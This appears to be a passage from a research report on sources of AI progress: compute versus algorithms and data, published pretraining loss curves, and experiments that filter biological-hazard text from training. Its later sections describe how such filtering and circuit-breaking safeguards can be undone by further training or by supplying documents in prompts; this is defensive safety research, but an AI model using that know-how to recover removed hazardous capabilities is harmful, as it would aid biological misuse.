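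By 2026 the gap had closed for some of the hardest targets. In May the research organization Biohub (2026) released ESMFold2, which even without an alignment is slightly better than AlphaFold 3 at predicting how antibodies bind their targets. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* reports success rates of 50 percent for ESMFold2 from single sequences and 47 percent for AlphaFold 3 with alignments, each plus or minus 2 points. With alignments, ESMFold2 reached 53 percent. For other protein pairs, Tamarind Bio's *ESMFold2 and ESM-C* reports 71 percent without alignments and 77 percent with them.

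Alignments still help, but only by a few points, less than the margin between AlphaFold 2 and its severely weakened version. Generating 1,000 candidate structures and keeping the one with the highest confidence score helped more, raising the antibody figure from 49 to 65 percent. Doing without alignments requires a large pretraining run. According to Biohub's *ESMC 6B* model card, the language model inside ESMFold2 took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP to train, more than a fifth of the pretraining compute of Olmo 3.

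Choosing the right related sequences is still a problem for systems that use them. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) proposes an agent that decides how widely to search and which sequences to keep for each protein. Because a new protein's true structure is unknown, the agent has to judge its choices by AlphaFold 3's confidence in its predictions, which may be misplaced.

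### Comparison with training compute

Davidson and colleagues converted several uses of deployment-time data into compute-equivalent gains:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt (GPT-3) | 2 to more than 26 | None |
| Retrieval added to a trained model (RETRO) | About 1 to 43 | Under 3.3% |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | 1 to more than 20 | About 0.1% |
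| Web browser (WebGPT) | About 13 | About 0.01% |

The additions cost little to develop, but some are expensive to use. Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding solved examples to a prompt makes each answer 5 to 50 times as expensive, because the model has to process the examples every time.

The gain of 43 for RETRO, a DeepMind system, probably overstates the gain in ability. It comes from predicting Wikipedia text, and on two other datasets there was almost no gain. Shao and colleagues later found that most of retrieval's benefit for predicting text came from passages that shared wording with the test documents, so a large improvement in loss can reflect copying. Removing those passages hardly changed the scores on Natural Questions.

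The figure for WebGPT estimates the value of post-training data, not the value of the browser. It comes from a comparison in which using eight times as many human demonstrations of browsing helped more than making the model thirteen times as large.

The results from the trillion-token store allow a newer estimate of how much training compute retrieval can replace. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so Llama 3 8B used about 8.6 times as much compute. Llama 2 7B with retrieval beat Llama 3 8B without it on factual questions, so retrieval helped at least as much on those questions as the extra compute did, if we ignore the other differences between the models. On MMLU, retrieval helped Llama 2 7B less than a 1.9-fold increase in compute, which is the difference between it and Llama 2 13B.

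Building the index took comparatively little compute. At two operations per parameter for each token, processing the whole store takes 2 × 177 million × 1.44 trillion, or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 0.6 percent of the compute used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

Extra pretraining compute cannot substitute for private or very recent information. No amount of extra pretraining on public text would give a model the contents of a contract that a user signed this morning, but the user can easily supply them by pasting the contract into the prompt.

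## What the record of released models shows

Ho and colleagues estimate from the published results of more than 200 language models that the compute needed to train a model to a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Such studies cover far larger models than the controlled experiments do. But developers changed their designs, data and compute at the same time, so the record is better evidence of total progress than of what architecture or data contributed.

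### How a regression separates compute from date

A statistical study of released models collects each model's score, training compute and release date, then fits a formula such as

score = a + b·log₁₀C + g·t

Here C is training compute and t is the release year. b is the number of points models gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and g is the number they gain each year at equal compute. The yearly compute-equivalent gain is 10^(g/b).

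If every developer used ten times as much compute each year and scores rose by 12 points a year, the added compute could account for all 12 points, or for 6 points with better efficiency accounting for the other 6. Both explanations would fit the results perfectly. The second implies that efficiency improves tenfold every year, since it adds as many points as a tenfold increase in compute. Researchers can choose between the two only because developers also release small models, so some old and new models have similar compute.

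Even a perfect estimate of g wouldn't show how much of the yearly gain came from better training data and how much from better architecture. Few developers describe their training text in a form that a regression can use, so the date serves as a proxy for better designs, cleaner text, more careful tuning and more practice on test-like questions.

### The halving time for language models

Ho and colleagues used 231 models tested on Wikipedia articles or on Penn Treebank, a much older collection of English text. They modified the scaling law so that each year of progress makes every parameter and every token count for more:

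L = A·e^(−pt)/N^α + B·e^(−qt)/D^β

The rates p and q measure how quickly the two kinds of efficiency improve. The researchers left out the irreducible loss E because they could not estimate it well from their data. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the performance of held-out models.

"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates, in its preferred version, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval implies a saving of anywhere from about 190× to 17 million×. The paper's total of 22,000× for 2014 to 2023 is therefore very uncertain, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a saving even half that large.

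Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, which is somewhat under two thirds of the combined growth on a log scale. When Ho and colleagues instead used Shapley values to break down the improvement between particular pairs of models, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of it to larger models and datasets.

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by letting their formula lower the loss of every transformer by a fixed proportion. The best fit was 4.6 percent, equivalent to a 7.2× increase in compute, with a confidence interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, 7.2× is about two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60× to this study, but it probably comes from an earlier translation result of 61× that the study cites.

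A fixed proportion also assumes that the transformer helps about equally at every scale. The formula gives 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× at 10^25, so it couldn't have shown the widening gap that Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers.

Ho and colleagues attribute 17 percent of the improvement between a recurrent network from 2012 and GPT-3 to greater data efficiency and 2 percent to greater parameter efficiency. The data efficiency figure includes gains from both cleaner text and networks that learn more from the same text. Their method can't separate the two, so the 17 percent isn't a direct estimate of data's share.

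### Image classification

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* used a similar method two years earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset of 124 models tested on ImageNet and modeled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. They found that compute requirements halved every nine months, with a confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

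The share of improvement credited to algorithms depends on which models one compares. Algorithms account for 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to ResNeXt-101, when both are trained on the same number of images. From AlexNet to the largest vision transformer in the study, algorithms account for 42 percent, compute for 44 percent and data for 15 percent.

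The formula measures data by the number of images. The vision transformers learned from Google's private image collections, which differ from ImageNet in content as well as size, but the formula accounts only for the difference in size. If those images were more useful than ImageNet's, the formula would attribute the resulting gain to algorithms or compute.

In this study, nearly all of the efficiency gain is in compute, and the gain in data efficiency is too small to distinguish from zero. That is almost the reverse of the result for language. The two fields may differ, but the contrast may also come from the choice of formula, because one study's formula contains compute where the other's contains parameters. I put little weight on how either study divides the gain between the two kinds of efficiency.

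### Whitfill's criticism

In 2025 the economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that the estimates of Ho and colleagues could be biased because developers don't choose their compute at random. If a recipe does well in small tests, its developer may use more compute to scale it up. Bigger models then do better partly because their recipes were better, but the regression attributes that advantage to compute.

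An example with invented numbers shows how large the error could be. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points (b = 6), a year of progress at fixed compute also adds 6 (g = 6), and compute grows tenfold each year. The true efficiency gain is then tenfold a year. Suppose also that, among models released in the same year, those with ten times the compute have better recipes, worth 2 extra points. The regression attributes those points to compute and estimates b = 8. Because compute grows tenfold each year, it also attributes 2 points of each year's progress to compute and estimates g = 4. The estimated efficiency gain is 10^(4/8), or about 3.2× a year.

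The bias can also go the other way. If developers with weak recipes use more compute to make up for them, and the difference is again 2 points, the regression gives b = 4 and g = 8, which implies a gain of 100× a year. Adding more models wouldn't correct either error. That would take differences in compute unrelated to recipe quality, such as those in a controlled experiment.

### Differences among 809 language models

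*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* adds the developer's identity to the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and left out reasoning models. They fitted

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after a correction for guessing. The term δ depends on the release period and represents progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer, and ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

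Dividing an effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. With β = 0.789, the latest period's effect of 0.692 is equivalent to 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5 times as much compute. Differences between developers were equivalent to as much as 61 times the compute. Even within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

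For the highest-scoring models, compute still accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' advantages 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3. This negative term means that GPT-4.5 uses compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B does relative to Meta's.

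That result relies on an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 10^27.6 FLOP. If the estimate were ten times too high, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9 under the same coefficients, and the model-specific term would subtract about 0.5 instead of 1.3. The researchers repeated the analysis without the models whose compute estimates came from that source, and compute remained the main factor at the frontier.

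The 7.5× figure for shared progress is less certain. The gain was already 7.8× in the middle release period, so the formula gives no further shared progress between then and early 2025. Among major developers alone, the gain over the whole period was about 2.2×, which is within the margin of error of no gain.

The developer term also combines the effect of data with the effects of everything else a company does well. Microsoft, which trained its Phi models on synthetic textbooks, has one of the largest advantages, about 60×. This suggests data explains much of Microsoft's advantage, though some of that advantage may not extend beyond the benchmarks.

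Nvidia's advantage is about as large, but it depended on already having a larger model. The study finds that the compute major developers needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, and the last model in that comparison is Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made it by removing parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and then distilling the original into what was left. Training the original on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 300 times the compute that the study counts for Minitron.

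Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of others. The researchers found training data sizes for 211 base models that appear in 770 entries on the leaderboard they used. They often assigned a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model. Differences in post-training data can therefore be captured by the model-specific term, which accounts for 47 percent of the variation in scores.

### Practice for the test

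Newer models may score higher at equal compute because their developers trained them on data that resembles the tests. In 2024 Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt called this "training on the test task". For example, a developer who adds other multiple-choice exams to the training text gives the model practice for MMLU without including any of its questions.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares more than fifty open base models, grouped by whether they were released before or after November 2023. At equal training compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU and by more than twice as much on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same task-related data, a large set of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. After that, the newer models' lead almost disappeared on both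 tests, and what remained was too small to distinguish from zero.

The newer models' advantage should have survived the extra practice if it came from better architectures. Models with more training compute still scored higher after the practice. The newer models' lead also depended on question format. On two other benchmarks, they did no better than older models at equal compute when they had to complete a sentence, but they scored higher when the same questions were multiple choice.

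This is stronger evidence than a regression on dates alone, because the researchers intervened on the models. It shows that a rising score at fixed compute can reflect a narrow change in data, and the 809-model study uses a benchmark of the same kind as MMLU. But it covers only two main benchmarks and a few years when nearly all the models were transformers, so it doesn't show that data explains progress in general.

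### Millidge, Byrnes and Ho

Beren Millidge, co-founder of the AI company Zyphra, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Open language models still have much the same structure as GPT-2, with fairly small changes to attention, normalization and position encoding. Since GPT-2, developers have greatly improved how they filter, mix and generate training text.

Patel and Han's experiment supports Millidge for 2019 to 2025, when data gave a gain of 12.0× and model recipes 3.7×. But his argument works only because it starts after the transformer was introduced. He also counts distillation as a data gain, although part of that gain comes from the teacher model's compute and design. And if newer corpora mainly prepare models for familiar benchmarks, Millidge may be right about the scores but overstate the improvement in general ability.

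Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks there have been few true gains in the learning algorithm. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he distinguishes these gains from software that runs the same calculation faster, better data, and changes that give a model a new ability, such as reading longer texts. He estimates that the gains since 2018, excluding the transformer, total perhaps 10×. That is about 1.4× a year over seven years, compared with the 2.7× a year implied by a halving time of 8.4 months.

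The 10× figure is a judgment based on other people's results, and some evidence suggests it is too low. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut training time 31-fold in under two years without replacing the corpus, though part of the gain came from faster software, and most of the tricks have been tested only on small models. His count may also omit changes that mainly keep large training runs stable.

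Anson Ho, the lead author of the study of 231 models, accepts that better data accounts for part of his estimate, and stresses that the value of an innovation can depend on scale. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that some recent innovations may give little or no benefit in small models, where older designs can be more efficient. The best experimental support for this view is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the gap between LSTMs and transformers widens with scale. The objection is that the largest gains are at sizes far beyond any that have been tested.

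Much of the disagreement comes from different starting dates and definitions. The transformer accounts for a large part of the progress since 2012, but experiments suggest that data has mattered more since 2019, at least for small models and common benchmarks. The historical record can't settle the rest of the disagreement, because better data, many small algorithmic gains and a few scale-dependent ones would all raise scores for the same compute.

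### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2026, two leading companies published the pretraining losses of their models, figures that laboratories had almost always kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from its codebase that it had kept out of training.

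GPT-4o, from 2024, has a loss of 0.904, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from late 2026, has 0.761. The geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from about 40 percent to 47 percent.

Most of that improvement came in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out its newest internal model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures, gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times for the speedup.

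Anthropic followed on December 4, when its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own curve. The same Chinese report gives these values:

| Anthropic model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
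| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. These numbers therefore don't mean that Anthropic's models predict text better than OpenAI's.

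Anthropic's progress sped up much less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the November model, which is around 2.4 times as fast. Even this speedup may be an overestimate. The November model is unreleased, so its date probably comes sooner after training than the dates of the released models, which makes the final decline look steeper.

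### Explanations for the acceleration

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's curve is that the company caught up on delayed work. In a LessWrong forum comment, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary improvements at once and use the computing power that had built up.

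This explanation fits both the flat and steep parts of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If progress was unusually slow in that period, a return to the normal rate plus some catching up would look like a dramatic acceleration. The explanation relies on public remarks and outside guesses about OpenAI's training runs, but it doesn't require a sudden change in how quickly researchers make discoveries.

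Larger training runs could also explain part of the fall in loss. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same graph with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would show how much loss improved at equal compute.

Compute seems to explain less of the capability of Anthropic's models. The company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for this, but "algorithmic progress" often includes better data. Kaplan adds that developers still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can therefore use less compute on the training run and more on preparing its data.

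The acceleration may also be partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the shape, but mentions a concern about OpenAI's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to raise the loss per token. If the published figures don't correct for this, they understate GPT-4o's progress, making the early line too flat and the later speedup too large. This couldn't cause the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

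The choice of test text could matter more, because all of it is code from one company. Raschka suggests that some pretraining gains may come from finding the right share of code in the training mix. A model trained on more code would have a lower loss on OpenAI's test, even if it became no better at predicting novels or medical papers. OpenAI could check this by publishing the same curve for several kinds of text.

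### Why the curves cannot separate data from architecture

Let M be the compute-equivalent gain from better model recipes and Q the gain from better data. In the simplest version of the scaling law, both multiply physical compute:

L − E = K·(C·M·Q)^(−a)

where K and a are constants. The speed at which the loss falls is then

a·(L − E)·(g_C + g_M + g_Q)

where the three g's are the yearly growth rates of compute, recipe gains and data gains. A loss curve gives only the speed on the left side of this relationship, so it can't show which of the three rates went up. A graph against compute would reveal g_M + g_Q, but still wouldn't divide that sum between architecture and data.

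The formula also shows how unusual the acceleration would be if the early rate had been normal. The loss should fall more slowly as L approaches E, so a sevenfold speedup requires the sum of the three rates to rise more than sevenfold. If the product C·M·Q had tripled every year before 2026, it would now have to grow by a factor of more than 2,400 a year. It is hard to believe that growth this fast could continue for long, which is another reason to suspect that earlier delays or the test itself explain much of the change.

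Patel and Han found that gains from data and recipes overlap, so M and Q don't simply multiply as they do in the formula. A new corpus can also change E and a for a particular test set. To isolate either contribution, OpenAI would have to train its new design on its old text, or its old design on its new text, and publish the loss.

### GPT-4o and o3

Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens in post-training. Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models shows how much that can be. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

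| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on the public version of the index, which gives o3 a similar score of 147. At that pace, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress.

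Loss correctly ranks GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both answer without reasoning at length. The ranking fails when it includes o1 and o3, which learned to reason at length before they answer. A limit on development based on loss alone would thus treat GPT-4.5 as more advanced than o3. Claude models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

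*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The two models have nearly equal losses, which suggests that their base models are the same or very similar, so a new architecture is unlikely to explain the gap. The tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning count as training data in this report, so this is one of the clearest cases of new data making a nearly unchanged network more capable.

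But data doesn't account for all of this progress. Epoch AI points out that developers began to use more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer over the same few months. The score of 149 reflects all three changes, and the record of released models can't show how much each contributed. One of Epoch AI's four measures of progress showed no acceleration. That measure is WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such tasks, which would mean that the gains depend on which tasks developers train on.

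Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data. He is unsure that it applies to closed models. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a different pretraining corpus can improve benchmark scores at equal loss.

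The loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026, but their capability scores didn't accelerate to the same degree. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has proposed that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If so, a better base model might gain less from long reasoning than expected from its loss. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

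## Experiments that remove hazardous data from training

A developer who suspects that a dangerous ability comes from particular training data can remove that data and train the model again. When researchers removed text related to biological threats, a 6.9-billion-parameter model's score on one test of such knowledge fell from 36 percent to chance, while its general scores barely changed. This is more direct evidence than the record of released models can provide.

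### How a removal experiment works

Researchers train two models with the same architecture, training recipe and compute, one on the full corpus and one on a copy filtered to remove hazardous data. They compare the models on hazardous knowledge and general ability. The filter succeeds if the hazardous knowledge score falls and the general ability scores stay the same, whereas quality filtering aims to raise scores.

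Filtering shortens the corpus, so researchers have to replace the text they remove. They can repeat some of the remaining text or add documents from a larger pool. In both cases, the comparison measures the effect of replacing hazardous text with other text.

If a model lacks an ability after certain text is removed from its training data, that text was necessary for the ability, at least for a model of that size. The text may still have contributed to an ability that survives the removal, because other documents can teach the same thing.

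Most studies measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany dangerous expertise. Each question has four options, so random guessing averages 25 percent correct.

### *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with the Pythia architecture on 550 billion tokens each. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialized biological terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder, two-stage filter passed the documents flagged by the term list to a small classifier and removed only those that the classifier also flagged. Building and running the two-stage filter for the whole corpus added less than 1 percent to the training compute.

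| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, completion | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strict in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Strict, then two-stage | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

In the completion version, the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The strict filter eliminated all above-chance performance on this version, but only about 42 percent of it on the multiple-choice version. Some of the remaining multiple-choice performance may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the full set of biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, but subtler clues may be left.

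The general scores also need some caution. Nearly all of the rise from 56.1 to 57.9 comes from one test, unrelated to biology, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. The replacement text may have helped, or the two training runs may have differed by chance.

The strict filter was also very broad. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it considered more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. By that standard, about nine in ten of the documents the strict filter removed were probably harmless. The experiment therefore links the lost knowledge to the removal of a wide range of technical biology, not just a few alarming documents.

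The team then trained the finished models further to test how well their ignorance lasted. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models with the best post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, quickly failed even when the further training used unrelated Wikipedia text. That training had no such effect on the filtered models.

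But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, but argue that good text on a dangerous subject would be harder to obtain than the computing power. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, agree that the computing requirement would be small and that suitable text may not be available. Filtering thus makes misuse harder but doesn't make the lost knowledge permanently unavailable.

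### Anthropic's study and its successor

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmfulness and trained pairs of models, one with the highest-scoring documents and one without. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent (each ±0.4 points). The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so filtering removed a third of the hazardous knowledge the test could measure. Scores on general knowledge, prose, code, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

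The effect is clear but partial, and the unfiltered model knew too little for the test to show much. The company called the model medium-sized but did not give its parameter count, so the result is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance*.

Anthropic later decided against filtering as its main defense against chemical and biological misuse. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, wrote that removing only directly relevant text had little effect on the models' abilities. Removing enough to make a difference would probably have taken out so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. He published no scores. A researcher who worked on *Deep Ignorance* replied that the results depend heavily on the filter and on what replaces the removed documents. In that study, adding general biology text had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

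The two positions are closer than they look. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* was broad, as Wei says a useful filter must be, and the paper counted a low score on factual questions as success. Wei wanted a model that couldn't help a user even with search tools, which is a much higher standard.

A finer filter might reduce the damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Because small models can't show much dangerous ability, they used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology. They trained transformers with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and measured the compute slowdown, which is the inverse of a compute-equivalent gain. On medical text, the largest model had a slowdown of about 30× with document filtering and over 7,000×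 with token filtering. The 7,000× figure is less certain because it seems to require extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model uses only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. Loss on medical text is also the measure that the filter affects most directly.

Other tests support the result, though. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores in other subjects did not fall noticeably. At equal loss on medical text, token filtering harmed biology performance less than document filtering, probably because a useful document can contain a few medical sentences.

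Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses. Nobody has published a test of this at the size of a leading commercial model.

A developer can also keep the hazardous text and change how the model learns from it. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) lets flagged text update only a designated set of parameters, then sets those parameters to zero after training. *DETER* (2026) uses the flagged text during pretraining to make the model harder to retrain on that subject later. Both methods change the model recipe, so a model's final knowledge depends on how it was trained on a text as well as on whether the text was in the corpus.

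### Evo 2 and protein models

Developers of biological models have relied on filtering more than most other AI developers. Evo 2, a model of DNA with versions of 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, was trained on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They found that the model predicted these genomes poorly, as well as the effects of mutations in the proteins of human viruses.

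No version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from the exclusion. Viral genomes may simply be hard to predict.

Later tests suggest the effect doesn't last. According to *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, further training on related data restored some of the missing predictive ability, though on one task performance was only modestly better than chance. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* concludes that the filtered knowledge could be restored with little effort or, in some cases, had never been fully removed.

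Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made the comparison that Evo 2 lacks by training protein language models with and without viral proteins. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and all used the ESM-2 architecture and trained for the same number of steps. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at predicting those proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions of others.

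One measure was how well a model ranks mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, rank correlation with laboratory results rose by 0.196 on viral proteins. The filtered models gained 0.071, or 36 percent as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99 percent as much as the unfiltered ones. Around a third of the improvement on viral proteins therefore came from general knowledge of proteins, and the rest required viral examples. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and some others showed almost none.

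Here too, further training on the missing kind of data restored nearly all of the lost performance. The compute required grew with model size but was modest even for the largest model. This matters for policy because developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's weights openly (AI Security Institute, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, 2026).

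### Limits of filtering as a safeguard

A user can supply the missing information at deployment, in the prompt or through retrieval, and this is the most basic weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that could each be asked with or without a relevant scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using such passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied documents together.

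One reply is that a person who can find the right document doesn't need the model to repeat it. That is reasonable for a single fact in one abstract, but less convincing for an agent that can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds. Wei cited models' growing ability to do their own research as a reason to doubt filtering.

A filter that does well on labeled examples may not do well on a real corpus. In the Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate classifier on synthetic documents. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

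A developer can compensate for a weak classifier by removing more text, but this also removes more useful science. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filtering gave large models a better balance between losing medical knowledge and keeping general ability, but lowered performance in all areas. They suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a version later trained on the removed material. This would work for a model that stays on a company's servers, but not for one that anyone can download.

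Harmful traits can also arise from training data that looks harmless, which a filter for hazardous subjects would miss.

Outsiders seldom know what AI companies filter from their training data. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies have the resources for this work but reveal very little about it.

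Companies that keep their weights private can also rely on other defenses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that switches to a less capable model when a user asks certain biology questions. Many switches had affected ordinary questions about health or schoolwork, so Anthropic updated the system, which cut the number of switches by about 85 percent. A company can change this kind of safeguard overnight, but it has to retrain the model to change a pretraining filter.

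### Specific text and general skill

Factual knowledge of a technical subject is the capability that most clearly depends on specific training data. Removing the relevant data made biology facts in *Deep Ignorance*, medical facts in the token-filtering study and viral proteins in the ESM-2 models harder for models to predict. Using extra compute to train on other data recovered only part of the lost performance.

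Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave leading language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Only the latest Claude models could predict it, and they failed when he shuffled the sequence. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is about as capable in general, showed no sign of the ability. Tu infers that Anthropic trained on large numbers of protein sequences. He didn't control the training data, so this is weaker evidence than a filtering experiment, but general skill seems unlikely to explain the gap.

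The same test also shows that specific data can teach a model more than a list of facts. The Claude models could still predict proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, and that had no close relatives among earlier proteins.

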